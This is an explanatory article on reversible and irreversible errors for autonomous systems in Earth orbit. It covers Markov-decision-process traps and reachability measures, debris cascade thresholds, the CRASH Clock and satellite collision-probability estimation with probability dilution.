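# Designing autonomous systems for environments where mistakes cannot be undone

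## Reversible and irreversible errors, and how objects move in orbit

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward a goal, with little or no human direction at the time. Many such systems work where mistakes are easy to undo. A robot vacuum cleaner that takes a wrong turn, for example, can turn back. Mistakes are much harder to undo in Earth orbit, where satellite operators are handing more of their decisions to software.

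On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided above northern Siberia with Cosmos 2251, a Russian one that had stopped working more than a decade earlier. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) gives the altitude as 780 km, the relative speed as about 11.5 km/s, and the number of catalogued fragments as more than 2,000. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2009), the first sign of trouble was that one satellite's signals stopped. Radars then began to find new objects along both orbits, and 783 had been catalogued by the end of March.

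The orbital data site CelesTrak ran a public screening service that gave some warning. According to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), the pair appeared in all 14 of the service's reports during the week before the collision, with a forecast miss distance that varied between 117 m and 1.8 km. The last report, issued less than two hours before impact, gave 584 m and ranked the pass 152nd among the more than 11,000 expected that week. Iridium's operators could not have known from those data that this pass was the one to worry about. After the collision, no command could undo the damage, and people could only track the fragments and wait for atmospheric drag to bring them down.

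### Traps and ways back

Researchers who study learning agents describe choices like this one with a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the standard form, which has five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a reward r(s, a), the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s
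- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now

A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding, from experience, a policy that earns a high total discounted reward.

In a simple model, a satellite can be in one of three states: on station, off station after a dodge, or wrecked. Each step lasts a day, and the satellite earns a reward of 1 on station and 0 in the other two states. At each step it can burn its thruster or wait. A burn moves it from on station to off station, or back again. If it waits off station, it stays there. If it waits on station, a piece of debris hits and wrecks it with a small probability q; otherwise it stays there. Once wrecked, it stays wrecked whichever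 action it takes.

The step off station is reversible, since one more burn undoes it. The collision is irreversible, because no policy leads back from it. The wreck is a trap, which is a state, or in larger models a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly forever. Without the wreck, the environment would be ergodic, meaning that the agent could get from every state to every other and no error would be permanent. A satellite that dodges unnecessarily loses one day's reward, but one that waits when it needed to dodge loses the reward for every day afterward.

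Real cases seldom divide so cleanly, and Krakovna and colleagues supply a measure that allows for degrees. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a second discount factor that serves only this purpose. With γᵣ = 1, R is simply the best available probability of ever getting to y. With γᵣ below 1, a slow return scores lower than a quick one.

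The score depends heavily on that factor. At 0.99 per day, a return that takes one day scores 0.99, one that takes 100 days scores about 0.37, and one that takes 17 years scores practically zero. At 0.9999 per day, the 17-year return scores about 0.54. Neither factor is the correct one, and whoever sets it is deciding how long a return can take and still count. In practice, an irreversible change is one after which some earlier states cannot be reached, or can be reached only by spending so much time or so many resources that returning is useless.

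Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on what the designer includes in the description of a state. The example left out propellant. If the state includes it, no burn is reversible, because the satellite returns to its station with less fuel. A strict yes-or-no test would then put a routine avoidance maneuver in the same class as a collision. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a household example, in which a penalty for making the earlier state unreachable is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their remedy belongs to the research on impact measures, which measure how much an agent changes its environment and are subtracted from its reward.

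### Low Earth orbit

The European Space Agency's annual report on the space environment (ESA, 2026) defines low Earth orbit as everything up to an altitude of 2,000 km. Objects there travel at 7 to 8 km/s, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on orbital debris. Gravity sets the speed of a given circular orbit, so a satellite cannot brake for a crossing as a car does. If two objects move at speed v and their paths cross at an angle θ, they close at 2v sin(θ/2). At 7.5 km/s and a right angle, the closing speed is 10.6 km/s, close to the average impact speed of 10 km/s that NASA gives. Head-on, they would close at 15 km/s. But two spacecraft in the same orbit, one a little behind the other, have almost no closing speed, which is why docking is possible.

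Thin air extends well into low Earth orbit. It takes a little energy from an object on every orbit, so the object sinks into denser air and then falls faster. How long an object stays up depends mainly on its altitude. NASA's 2009 newsletter includes a ten-year tally of 65 pieces of debris from the International Space Station, which then flew at about 350 km. The pieces stayed up for less than two months on average. NASA says debris below 600 km normally comes down within several years. At 800 km the descent often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km it takes a thousand years or more. A light, flat piece falls sooner than a compact one because it meets more air for its mass. Solar activity also speeds the fall by expanding the upper atmosphere.

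Two break-ups show how debris can stay in orbit longer at higher altitudes. In 1985 the US Air Force destroyed a satellite at 525 km in a weapons test, and Lewis and Kessler report that all 285 catalogued fragments re-entered within about 15 years. The 2009 collision between Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 happened some 250 km higher. According to Orbital Radar's *Cosmos-2251 / Iridium 33 Collision (2009)*, 612 of 1,714 pieces of Cosmos 2251 and 115 of 656 pieces of Iridium 33 were still in orbit by October 2026, or roughly three in ten overall.

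The debris has fallen faster than early forecasts predicted. In August 2009 CelesTrak expected more than half of the Iridium pieces to stay in orbit for over a century, but more than four fifths of them have already come down. The calculation treated each fragment as a sphere with the satellite's average density. Real fragments, many of them probably bits of panel and foil, seem to have experienced more drag. The collision also threw pieces into both higher and lower orbits, and the lower ones came down first. The pieces still in orbit are mostly the higher ones, so the remaining three tenths of the debris will take much longer to fall than the first seven tenths did.

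Drag clears debris from the lower part of low Earth orbit, and the effect is easy to see in the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's running census. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* listed 15,187 catalogued objects in the lower part, of which 14,770 were working satellites and only 32 were debris fragments. The upper part held almost as many objects, 14,234, but just 1,504 were working satellites and 9,166 were fragments. Some of the contrast arises because operators have filled the lower part recently.

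Counts of satellites and other objects in orbit differ by source. ESA gave about 15,800 working satellites and 47,360 tracked objects on 2 November 2026. Three weeks later, McDowell gave 17,316 working satellites, 11,177 of them in SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation, and 35,163 catalogued objects. The object counts probably differ because they come from different catalogues. ESA draws on several surveillance networks, while McDowell's total is close to that of the American network alone. No catalogue covers small objects, so their numbers are estimated with statistical models. The table shows ESA's model estimates, what the US network can track according to NASA, and the typical damage from an impact at 10 km/s according to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*.

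| Size | Estimated number in orbit | Tracking | Effect on a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 68,450, including about 11,300 working satellites | Routine | Complete break-up |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.5 million | Mostly too small to follow | Disabled, possibly broken up |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million | None; radars only sample the population | Local damage or loss of a subsystem |

Debris in the middle row is too large for shielding to stop and too small for surveillance radars to track. The space station's shielding, the heaviest ever flown, normally stops debris up to 1 cm across, and the radars follow objects from about 10 cm. Avoidance software, however good, cannot reduce the risk from debris between those sizes.

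### Propellant, satellites and debris clouds

The mildest permanent loss in orbit is spent propellant. A satellite can return to its place after avoiding a collision, but few satellites can refuel. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Starlink satellites now make more than 40 avoidance maneuvers each per year. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that forecasts are so uncertain that satellites often shorten their working lives by burning fuel to avoid "ghosts". The loss from each maneuver is small and falls on the satellite's owner, who can plan for it.

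A dead satellite is a larger loss, though its owner may still be able to recover from it. Iridium 33 never worked again, but the company had spares in orbit, so it could restore the network's service to customers. For everyone else, the problem is that a dead satellite cannot get out of the way. McDowell counts about 3,100 of them. A millimetre-sized fragment that hits a fuel tank or battery can end a mission without breaking the craft up, as NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) explains. The disabled craft may collide with something years later and make more debris, which endangers other operators' satellites. Much of the danger depends on the altitude at which the satellite died. At 500 km, air drag will remove it within years, but at 800 km that may take centuries.

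A cloud of fragments harms people who had no part in the error. Six months after the 2009 collision, CelesTrak searched a single week for passes within 5 km of the new debris. It found 488 involving Iridium's own satellites and 141 involving those of Orbcomm, a different company. Each such pass can require an operator to use propellant to avoid a collision, or can destroy a satellite. The fragments can also hit other objects and produce more fragments. Above a certain density of objects, this process could grow without limit.

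Space agencies' disposal rules in effect contain a discount factor. The long-standing international guideline allows a satellite to stay in low Earth orbit for at most 25 years after its mission ends. In 2023, ESA cut the limit for its own projects to 5 years. It also requires that a dead satellite have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm on its way down.

### When doing nothing is safe

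Most of the decisions that carry these risks arise during conjunctions and close approaches. A conjunction is a predicted close pass between two unrelated objects. In a close approach, one spacecraft deliberately flies up to another to inspect, dock with or grab it.

Krakovna and colleagues give their agent a "noop", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Doing nothing is the safe choice for many machines, which engineers build to stop when something goes wrong, but it may be fatal in a conjunction. When Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 collided in 2009, Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre and no one had commanded Iridium 33 to. Two satellites a kilometre apart and closing at 11.5 km/s will meet in less than a tenth of a second, so the decision has to come hours or days earlier, based on forecasts that may still change by a kilometre overnight. Manoeuvring every time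 doesn't solve the problem either, because each burn uses propellant and may put the satellite in the path of another object.

In a close approach, the relative speeds are low because the two craft share nearly the same orbit, and the planner can choose the path in advance. A well-planned path is passively safe, meaning that if all thrust stops, the spacecraft drifts clear of its target. If a fault shuts down the engine on such a path, the attempt fails, but the crew or the software can try again. The danger comes from a wrong burn or a path without passive safety.

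How much of either operation should run on board depends partly on time. Slides from the CEAS (2026) conference on guidance, navigation and control, a European aerospace meeting, trace spacecraft autonomy to tasks that leave too little time to send commands through the ground. That describes the last metres of a docking well, but it fits conjunctions less well, since the Iridium pass was in public forecasts for six days. For conjunctions, the pressure to automate comes from the number of maneuvers. Starlink made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day.

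GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* describes the four levels that European engineers use to grade spacecraft autonomy. At E1, people on the ground control the mission in real time, and the spacecraft stores a few timed commands for safety. At E2, it carries out a schedule written in advance on the ground. At E3, it reacts to events by running stored procedures, and at E4, it receives a goal and makes or revises the plan itself. The standard behind these levels, ECSS's *Space segment operability*, was revised in October 2025. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) instead proposes six levels, modeled on those for cars and aircraft, and extends the idea to whole constellations and their ground stations. Starlink's system, which automatically starts a maneuver when the computed chance of collision passes a threshold, would be at about E3.

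The European levels are based on how much of the planning happens on board and don't account for the consequences of a wrong decision. A program allowed to make an avoidance manoeuvre that uses a little propellant unnecessarily can have the same level as one allowed to fire a thruster twenty metres from another spacecraft.

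## Measuring how close an orbit is to runaway debris growth

The harm a wrong maneuver can do depends on what else is in the orbit. Anyone who designs or licenses a system for an orbit therefore needs to know how close that orbit is to the point where collisions keep causing more collisions.

In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA pointed out that as an orbit gets more crowded, collisions increase faster than the removal of debris by air drag. Drag removes a roughly constant share of the debris each year, so doubling the number of objects doubles the number removed. But it roughly quadruples the number of collisions, because there are twice as many objects and each has twice as many others to hit. Above a certain density, collisions make fragments faster than drag removes them, and the extra fragments cause further collisions. This cascade is now usually called the Kessler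 syndrome.

### The critical number of intact objects

Kessler and Phillip Anz-Meador turned the idea into a formula in 2001, and Lewis and Kessler updated it in 2025 with data from later break-ups. The formula gives the number of intact objects (whole satellites and rocket stages) that can stay above a chosen altitude before the fragments multiply without limit. It assumes that collisions happen at random, that nothing maneuvers, and that operators replace lost objects to keep the number of intact ones constant.

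Let n be the number of intact objects per cubic metre, f the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, and U the volume of the region. A fragment is dangerous if it is heavy enough to break up a whole satellite. At 10 km/s that takes about 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass, or 0.6 kg for a satellite of 750 kg. The number of break-ups per second is

B = n²σᵢVU + nfσVU

where V is the average relative speed, σᵢ is the collision cross-section of two intact objects, and σ is that of an intact object and a fragment. A cross-section is the target area that one object presents to the other. The n² term would normally carry a factor of ½, to avoid counting each pair twice, but a collision between two intact objects causes two break-ups, so the factor cancels.

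Drag brings the fragments down. In a circular orbit of radius a, a fragment loses height at the rate

da/dt = aρCvₒ(A/m)

where ρ is the density of the air, C is the drag coefficient, vₒ is the orbital speed and A/m is the fragment's area divided by its mass. With the values used below, a typical dangerous fragment at 600 km sinks about 10 m per day.

The slower a fragment sinks through a layer of space, the longer it endangers the satellites there. Adding up the density that all the dangerous fragments from one break-up contribute at a given altitude, over the whole time they take to pass through it, gives

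J = N₀W(m/A) / (4πa³ρCvₒ)

where N₀ is the number of dangerous fragments per break-up, m/A is now their average mass per unit area, and W is a small correction because their orbits are not perfectly circular.

If break-ups continue at a steady rate B, the density of fragments settles at f = BJ. Substituting the expression for B, solving for f, and writing N = nU for the number of intact objects gives

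f = nNσᵢVJ / (1 − NσVJ)

(Lewis and Kessler print σᵢ instead of σ in this denominator, apparently a slip, since their final formula has σ.) The product NσVJ is the average number of intact objects that the fragments from one break-up go on to destroy. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is 0.5, each break-up causes half of another, which causes a quarter of another, and the total stays finite. As it approaches 1, the density of fragments grows without limit. Setting it equal to 1 gives the runaway threshold:

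Nᵣ = 4πa³vₒρC / (N₀W(m/A)Vσ)

Fragments can start to increase well before that. Lewis and Kessler's unstable threshold is the number of intact objects at which collisions would just maintain the present density of fragments, which they take to be the density of intact objects divided by k. Setting f = n/k gives

Nᵤ = Nᵣσ / (σ + kσᵢ)

Between the two thresholds, the number of fragments rises to a higher level and then stays there. It would keep rising indefinitely above the runaway threshold.

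The table gives Lewis and Kessler's values for the 2025 population. The first three rows are for an altitude of 600 km and use a round figure for the air density.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Distance from the center of the Earth | 6,978 km |
| vₒ | Orbital speed | 7.56 km/s |
| ρ | Air density | 10⁻¹³ kg/m³ |
| C | Drag coefficient | 2.2 |
| N₀ | Dangerous fragments per break-up | 112 |
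| W | Correction for orbit shape | 1.1 |
| m/A | Average mass per area of those fragments | 102 kg/m² |
| V | Average relative speed | 7.5 km/s |
| σ | Cross-section, intact object and fragment | 18 m² |
| σᵢ | Cross-section, two intact objects | 60 m² |
| k | Ratio of intact objects to dangerous fragments | 2 |

In metres, kilograms and seconds, the numerator of the runaway formula is 7.10 × 10¹² and the denominator is 1.70 × 10⁹, which gives a runaway threshold of about 4,185 intact objects above 600 km. Multiplying this by 18/138 gives an unstable threshold of about 546.

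Both thresholds are proportional to air density. Halving the density lowers them to about 2,090 and 270, and doubling it raises them to about 8,370 and 1,090. Air density falls roughly tenfold between 600 and 800 km, so the higher orbit can hold far fewer objects. Carbon dioxide also lowers the density at a given altitude by cooling the upper atmosphere. Matthew Brown of the University of Birmingham and colleagues found that greenhouse gases could cut orbit's capacity for satellites by up to half, according to Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky*.

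The number of dangerous fragments per break-up is uncertain. Lewis and Kessler's figure of 112 is the median of six break-ups that ranged from 25 to 145. Using 25 would put the runaway threshold at an altitude of 600 km at about 18,700, while using 145 would lower it to about 3,200. They consider the lowest count, from Iridium 33, an outlier. They also have no comparable data for the high-speed break-up of a rocket stage, which they call the model's largest uncertainty.

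For March 2025, they counted about 10,000 intact objects between 450 and 1,020 km. The population was well above the unstable threshold at every altitude from 420 to 1,000 km. It was at or above the runaway threshold between 520 and 620 km, and far above it between 620 and 1,000 km. In the February 1999 catalogue, only the region above about 800 km had passed the runaway threshold. Excluding rocket stages brought that region below the threshold too, but excluding them from the 2025 count made little difference.

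The thresholds changed much less than the population did. With the 2001 values, the threshold at 600 km would be about 5,460 rather than 4,185. The main change since then is that companies have launched thousands of satellites.

### Constellations that maneuver

Many of those satellites can maneuver to avoid collisions, but Lewis and Kessler left maneuvers out of the 2025 model because they thought the evidence for their effectiveness was too uncertain. The model therefore treats a working Starlink satellite like a dead rocket stage. In July 2026, Lewis wrote that leaving maneuvers out had probably made the 2025 results too pessimistic. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) adds maneuvers and disposal to the model and calculates how large each of 16 planned or existing constellations could be.

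Suppose satellites succeed in a share ε of their attempts to avoid collisions, and success cuts the collision rate to a fraction α of its original value. The remaining rate is then εα + 1 − ε of the original. Lewis sets ε to 1 and α to 0.01, so 1% of the risk remains. If no satellites failed, this would allow a constellation to be almost 100 times larger. He also assumes that 1% of satellites fail, after which they cannot maneuver and only drag brings them down. The result is sensitive to ε. If ε were 0.95, the remaining collision rate would be six times the one Lewis uses.

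Nine of the 16 constellations exceed a critical size, and six of those exceed the runaway threshold. With Lewis's initial satellite data, only Starmind (SpaceX's planned orbital data centers) and Guowang (a Chinese internet constellation) passed the runaway threshold among the first 14 he tested. The results for the other four depend on further assumptions, mostly about the satellites.

| Constellation above the runaway threshold | Planned satellites | Assumption behind the result |
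|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 1,000,000 | Satellites like a current Starlink; larger ones give the same result |
| E-Space (two systems combined) | 453,963 | Satellites have no propulsion |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | Satellites at least twice the mass and area of the first one |
| Project Sunrise | 51,600 | 300 of the satellites fly at 1,800 km |
| Stampede | 20,000 | Satellites like a current Starlink |
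| Guowang | 12,992 | Satellites like one already in orbit |

Stampede's runaway threshold at 700 km depends heavily on the choice of satellite. It would be 40,272 satellites, about twice the planned number, if they were like Amazon's, but only 16,824, fewer than planned, if they were like SpaceX's. For Project Sunrise, the choice hardly matters, because the runaway threshold at 1,800 km is less than one satellite.

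A constellation's size is a poor guide to its risk. Eutelsat Next, with 528 satellites, exceeds its unstable threshold, while a SpaceX mobile-phone constellation of 15,000 exceeds neither. Yet regulators usually assess the risk from a single satellite, and they count its risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can maneuver. Lewis argues they should assess whole constellations, including satellites on their way up or down.

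Most of his other assumptions favor the companies. He tests each constellation as if its orbit were otherwise empty, and he assumes that 99% of satellites are disposed of successfully. He also leaves out explosions and other non-collision break-ups, which ESA says are currently the main source of debris. In 2024 such events, mostly involving propulsion systems, added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments.

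Some experts doubt that such a simple model can settle the matter. 文 (2026) writes in *计划中的巨型卫星星座可能产生失控的空间碎片*, a Chinese news report on the paper, that Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, prefers the more detailed models that NASA and ESA use to follow individual satellites. Lewis acknowledged the uncertainty but replied that people have to make decisions despite it.

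Other researchers have published far higher limits. Scientific American describes a 2022 study that found room for 12.6 million spacecraft between 200 and 900 km, and a 2024 study that put the limit between 10 and 100 million. The 2022 figure assumes an almost perfectly ordered system. With so many satellites, even a tiny share of mishaps would cause hundreds of thousands of collisions a year and make some regions practically unusable. Miles Lifson of the Aerospace Corporation, who worked on both studies, told the magazine that a number of satellites is an "ill-posed" way to describe capacity. These limits show that good coordination could fit many more satellites into orbit, but an operator could not treat them as safe numbers to launch, so they contradict Lewis less directly than they seem to.

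### The CRASH Clock

The stability model covers decades or longer, but an operator may also want to know what could happen in a week if collision avoidance stopped working. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this, the CRASH (Collision Realization and Significant Harm) Clock. It gives the expected time until a possible collision between tracked objects if all satellites stopped maneuvering and lost control of their orientation.

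To calculate it, they divide low Earth orbit into layers 1 km thick and work out the average density of satellites, rocket bodies and debris in each. They then treat the objects like molecules in a gas. For one type of object, the rate of possible collisions in a layer is

Γ = ½n²AvL

where n is the density, A is the area within which a pass counts as a possible collision, v is the average relative speed and L is the volume of the layer. For two different types, the product of their densities replaces n² and the ½ disappears. If the orbits are circular and tilted at random, the average relative speed is 4/3 of the orbital speed, or about 10 km/s. Adding the rates for all layers and all pairs of types, then dividing 1 by the total, gives the clock.

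Thiele and colleagues work through the example of a thicker layer, one that spans 30 km at an altitude of around 550 km and holds roughly 3,600 satellites, at a density of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per cubic kilometre. If any pass within 10 m counts as a possible collision, A is about 300 m² and the rate is about 0.09 per day, or one every 11 days in that layer alone.

The full calculation uses a distance of 10 m for two satellites or rocket bodies, 5 m when one of the objects is debris, and 10 cm for two pieces of debris. Passes this close don't always end in a collision. Thiele and colleagues chose such large distances because some satellites are long and thin. A recent Starlink model is 29 m long, so two that had lost control of their orientation could touch even if their centres passed several metres apart.

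The current version of the paper gives 164 days for January 2018, 5.5 days for June 2025 and 2.5 days for 4 May 2026. Many reports still quote figures from the first version, which gave 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*, for example, uses the June 2025 figure. The researchers have since revised the paper in response to feedback.

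The values depend heavily on what counts as a possible collision. If the distances used for satellites are about half as large, the clock gives 701 days for 2018 and 23 days for 2025. With either set of distances, the time fell by a factor of about 30, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. Most of the fall came early in the decade. The *CRASH Clock* page, run by the researchers' Outer Space Institute, lists 102 days for the start of 2020, 26 for 2022 and 6.8 for 2024.

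The formula treats satellites as a random gas, which may seem unrealistic because operators arrange constellations to keep their satellites apart. Thiele and colleagues checked it by simulating the actual orbits. For June 2025, the simulation gave a pass within 1 km every 44 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds from the formula, and a pass within 100 m every 42 minutes, compared with 60. The results agree fairly well, although the simulated 100 m figure comes from a single run and neither calculation tests actual collisions. The Outer Space Institute also notes that the clock leaves out objects too small to track.

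Operators can use the clock to decide how quickly they must recover from a failure that affects a whole fleet, such as a software fault or a solar storm. If the clock reads τ, the chance of at least one possible collision within time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ). The chance in the first 24 hours is 17% when τ is 5.5 days and 33% when τ is 2.5 days. To keep the chance below 1%, operators would have had about 40 hours to restore control in 2018 and 36 minutes in May 2026. A real failure would rarely stop every satellite at once. Still, during the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all working satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days, and unpredictable drag made collision forecasts very difficult.

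Thiele and colleagues say that the clock does not measure when a cascade would begin. They compare a major collision to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Satellites would keep working afterward, but at greater risk.

### How permanent a cascade would be

In the stability model, "runaway" growth means that the number of fragments would become infinite after an infinite time, so the growth need not be fast. It also cannot continue forever, because the mass in orbit is finite. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, explains why a cascade would eventually slow down. Collisions break debris into smaller pieces, which drag removes sooner and which have less energy to break other objects.

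A cascade would also develop slowly, over decades to centuries according to Thiele and colleagues, and some researchers think the first stage has already begun. In *Tipping Points of Space Debris in Low Earth Orbit*, Nomura, Rella and colleagues (2024) estimate that in less than 200 years, debris could collide with a working mission once a year. People would have time to respond, though slow growth also makes it easy to delay.

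Altitude largely determines whether the damage could be undone. Most intact objects near 550 km are Starlink satellites, which would come down within years if SpaceX stopped replacing them. Most fragments there would also come down, though others would keep arriving from higher orbits. Higher up, dead satellites and rocket stages stay in orbit for centuries and can keep colliding even if nobody launches anything. Lewis told Scientific American that debris near 2,000 km can last 100,000 years. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, told the magazine that old rocket stages near 975 km have a 29% chance of a collision this year.

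ESA (2025) says debris would keep increasing even without new launches, and that preventing the worst outcome requires active removal, in which a spacecraft captures dead objects and brings them down. Better disposal of new satellites would help, but ESA finds that only 57% of recently retired satellites heavier than a tonne are in orbits they will leave within 25 years.

Nomura and colleagues' model shows how removal could reverse a cascade. Written with removal as a positive number, it is

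ds/dt = αs² − cs + γ

where s is the number of tracked pieces of debris, αs² is the number that collisions add each year, c is the share removed each year after allowing for explosions, and γ is the number that new missions add. They estimate α at 4 × 10⁻⁷ and c at between about 1% and 4%.

If c is 3% and γ is 500, debris tends toward a stable level of 25,000 pieces as long as it starts below 50,000. Above 50,000, it grows without limit, but acting soon after that point can still bring it back. Stopping the growth would take removing another 140 pieces a year at 60,000 pieces, and 10,500 a year at 200,000. If new missions added 1,000 pieces a year instead of 500, there would be no stable level unless c rose above 4%.

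These figures are only illustrative, because the model ignores altitude and could be calibrated only roughly. Removing a few heavy objects before they collide would probably do more good than removing many fragments afterward. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* cites a 2026 analysis which found that removing about 60 large objects a year could reverse the growth in debris. According to the site, no current program is on course to do that.

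A cascade in the higher orbits would therefore be irreversible in practice. Drag would take centuries to clear the debris, and removing it would cost more with every year of delay. The orbits could still be used, but Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation told Scientific American that operators would have to pay for better avoidance or more satellites, and that some orbits might become too expensive for almost anyone.

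### Launching through the debris

A more extreme fear is that debris could trap people on Earth by destroying every rocket that tries to leave. Forethought estimates the risk by multiplying the rate at which lethal debris crosses each square metre by the rocket's area and the time it spends in the debris. For a 100 m² rocket that spends 500 seconds in debris with a rate of 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second, the expected number of fatal hits is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one per two million launches.

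In the note's pessimistic case for the aftermath of an accidental cascade, the figure rises to 0.005, or about one launch in 200. If there were also 50 times as much mass in orbit, the figure would reach 0.25, and about 78% of launches would still get through. Shielding would increase that share.

Someone who deliberately released millimetre-sized pellets could do more harm. According to the note, 6,000 tons of them would cause ten fatal hits per launch and make launching almost impossible without better protection. The 6,000-ton figure seems to be an arithmetic slip, because the note's formula gives about 59,000 metric tons. Both figures assume that every pellet is the ideal size and every hit is fatal.

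Rockets are much more likely to survive than satellites in these estimates because they cross the debris in minutes, while satellites stay in it for years. In the scenario where one launch in 200 fails, a typical satellite in low Earth orbit would suffer about two lethal hits a year.

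## Estimating the probability that two objects will collide

The runaway threshold and the CRASH Clock describe the traffic in an orbit as a whole, but operators must decide how to respond to one pass at a time. They once relied on the forecast miss distance alone, which worked badly because a miss of 500 m is comfortable if the forecast is accurate to 20 m but worrying if it is accurate only to 500 m. By 1992, researchers working for the Space Shuttle program had developed the collision probability, or Pc, which takes the forecast's errors into account. Pc is the computed chance that the two objects in a conjunction will touch.

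### From tracking data to Pc

Radars, telescopes and satellite navigation receivers supply measurements, and every measurement contains some random error. Morris, Hejduk and Newman (2025), in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, write the measurements of one object as

M = h(X) + ε

where X is the object's true state (three numbers for position and three for velocity), h gives the measurements that perfect sensors would make of an object in that state, and ε is the sensor error. Software finds the state that fits the measurements best, giving accurate sensors more weight. The error in this estimate has the covariance

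Σ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹

where H describes how much each measurement would change if the state changed slightly, and W is the inverse of the covariance of the sensor errors. Plenty of accurate measurements make Σ small, and a few poor ones leave it large.

The software then carries the states and covariances of both objects forward to the moment of closest approach. The errors usually grow on the way, partly because nobody can forecast solar activity, and therefore air drag, exactly. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) gives the typical error as hundreds of metres. For forecasts made more than a week ahead, it can grow to kilometres.

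Subtracting one predicted position from the other gives the estimated miss. If the errors of the two objects are independent, adding their covariances gives the uncertainty of that estimate. Since most conjunctions last a fraction of a second, the calculation treats both paths as straight lines and looks only at the conjunction plane, which is perpendicular to the relative velocity. In this plane the miss is a pair of numbers and its uncertainty is an ellipse. The sizes of the two objects combine into a circle whose radius R, the hard-body radius, is the sum of their own radii. They collide if the true miss lies inside the circle. With the axes lined up with the ellipse,

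Pc = 1/(2πd₁d₂) ∬ exp{−½[(y₁ − ŷ₁)²/d₁² + (y₂ − ŷ₂)²/d₂²]} dy₁dy₂

where the integral covers the circle y₁² + y₂² ≤ R², ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two parts of the estimated miss, and d₁ and d₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. The straight-line assumption breaks down when two spacecraft drift slowly past each other, so this version of the formula does not suit docking or inspection.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, describe how NASA uses the probability of collision (Pc). Its analysts usually discover a conjunction seven days ahead and receive new estimates three times a day. The operator typically has to decide about two days before the pass, and the usual rule is to maneuver if Pc is then above 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

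### Probability dilution

Suppose that two objects have a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance D of 200 m, with the same error S in both directions. As long as S is much larger than R, the integral is close to

Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) exp(−D²/2S²)

The table shows how Pc is affected as the data get worse. The third column gives the highest Pc possible at each level of data quality, which occurs when the estimated miss distance is zero. The last column gives the chance that a real direct hit would produce a Pc above 10⁻⁴.

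| Error S | Pc for an estimated miss of 200 m | Highest possible Pc | Chance of detecting a direct hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻² | 99.5% |
| 141 m | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 96% |
| 500 m | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

An operator who follows the usual rule would maneuver with an error of 141 m but not with an error of 1,000 m, even though the estimated miss distance is the same and the data are worse in the second case. Engineers call this effect probability dilution.

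As S grows, the exponential part of the formula rises toward 1, because an estimated miss of 200 m is more compatible with a true miss of zero when the error is large. But R²/2S² falls, because the same total probability spreads over a larger area and less of it lands in the circle. Pc peaks when S is D/√2, which is 141 m here. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, call values of S below this the robust region and values above it the dilution region. A typical conjunction starts in the dilution region a week before closest approach, with a low Pc. Pc rises as new tracking shrinks the error, then drops sharply once the data are good enough to show that the objects will miss. If the objects are going to collide, Pc keeps rising toward 1.

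The detection rates come from a formula that Morris and colleagues use. If the operator maneuvers whenever Pc exceeds T, the chance of detecting a direct hit is about

1 − 2T·d₁d₂/R²

or zero if this is negative. In the example it reaches zero at an error of 707 m. Beyond that, no estimate can push Pc past the action line, even one that puts the two objects in exactly the same place.

Hejduk and colleagues compare the two kinds of low Pc to cars in a large parking lot. Someone told that two cars are at opposite ends of the lot knows that they are not side by side. If told only that both cars are in the lot, the same person can say that they are probably not side by side, but doesn't know where either one is parked.

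Balch and colleagues add that random movement and poor knowledge have different effects. If two satellites are on a collision course, a large random push from a faulty thruster on one of them will probably make them miss, but recalculating their paths from worse data leaves them on the same course.

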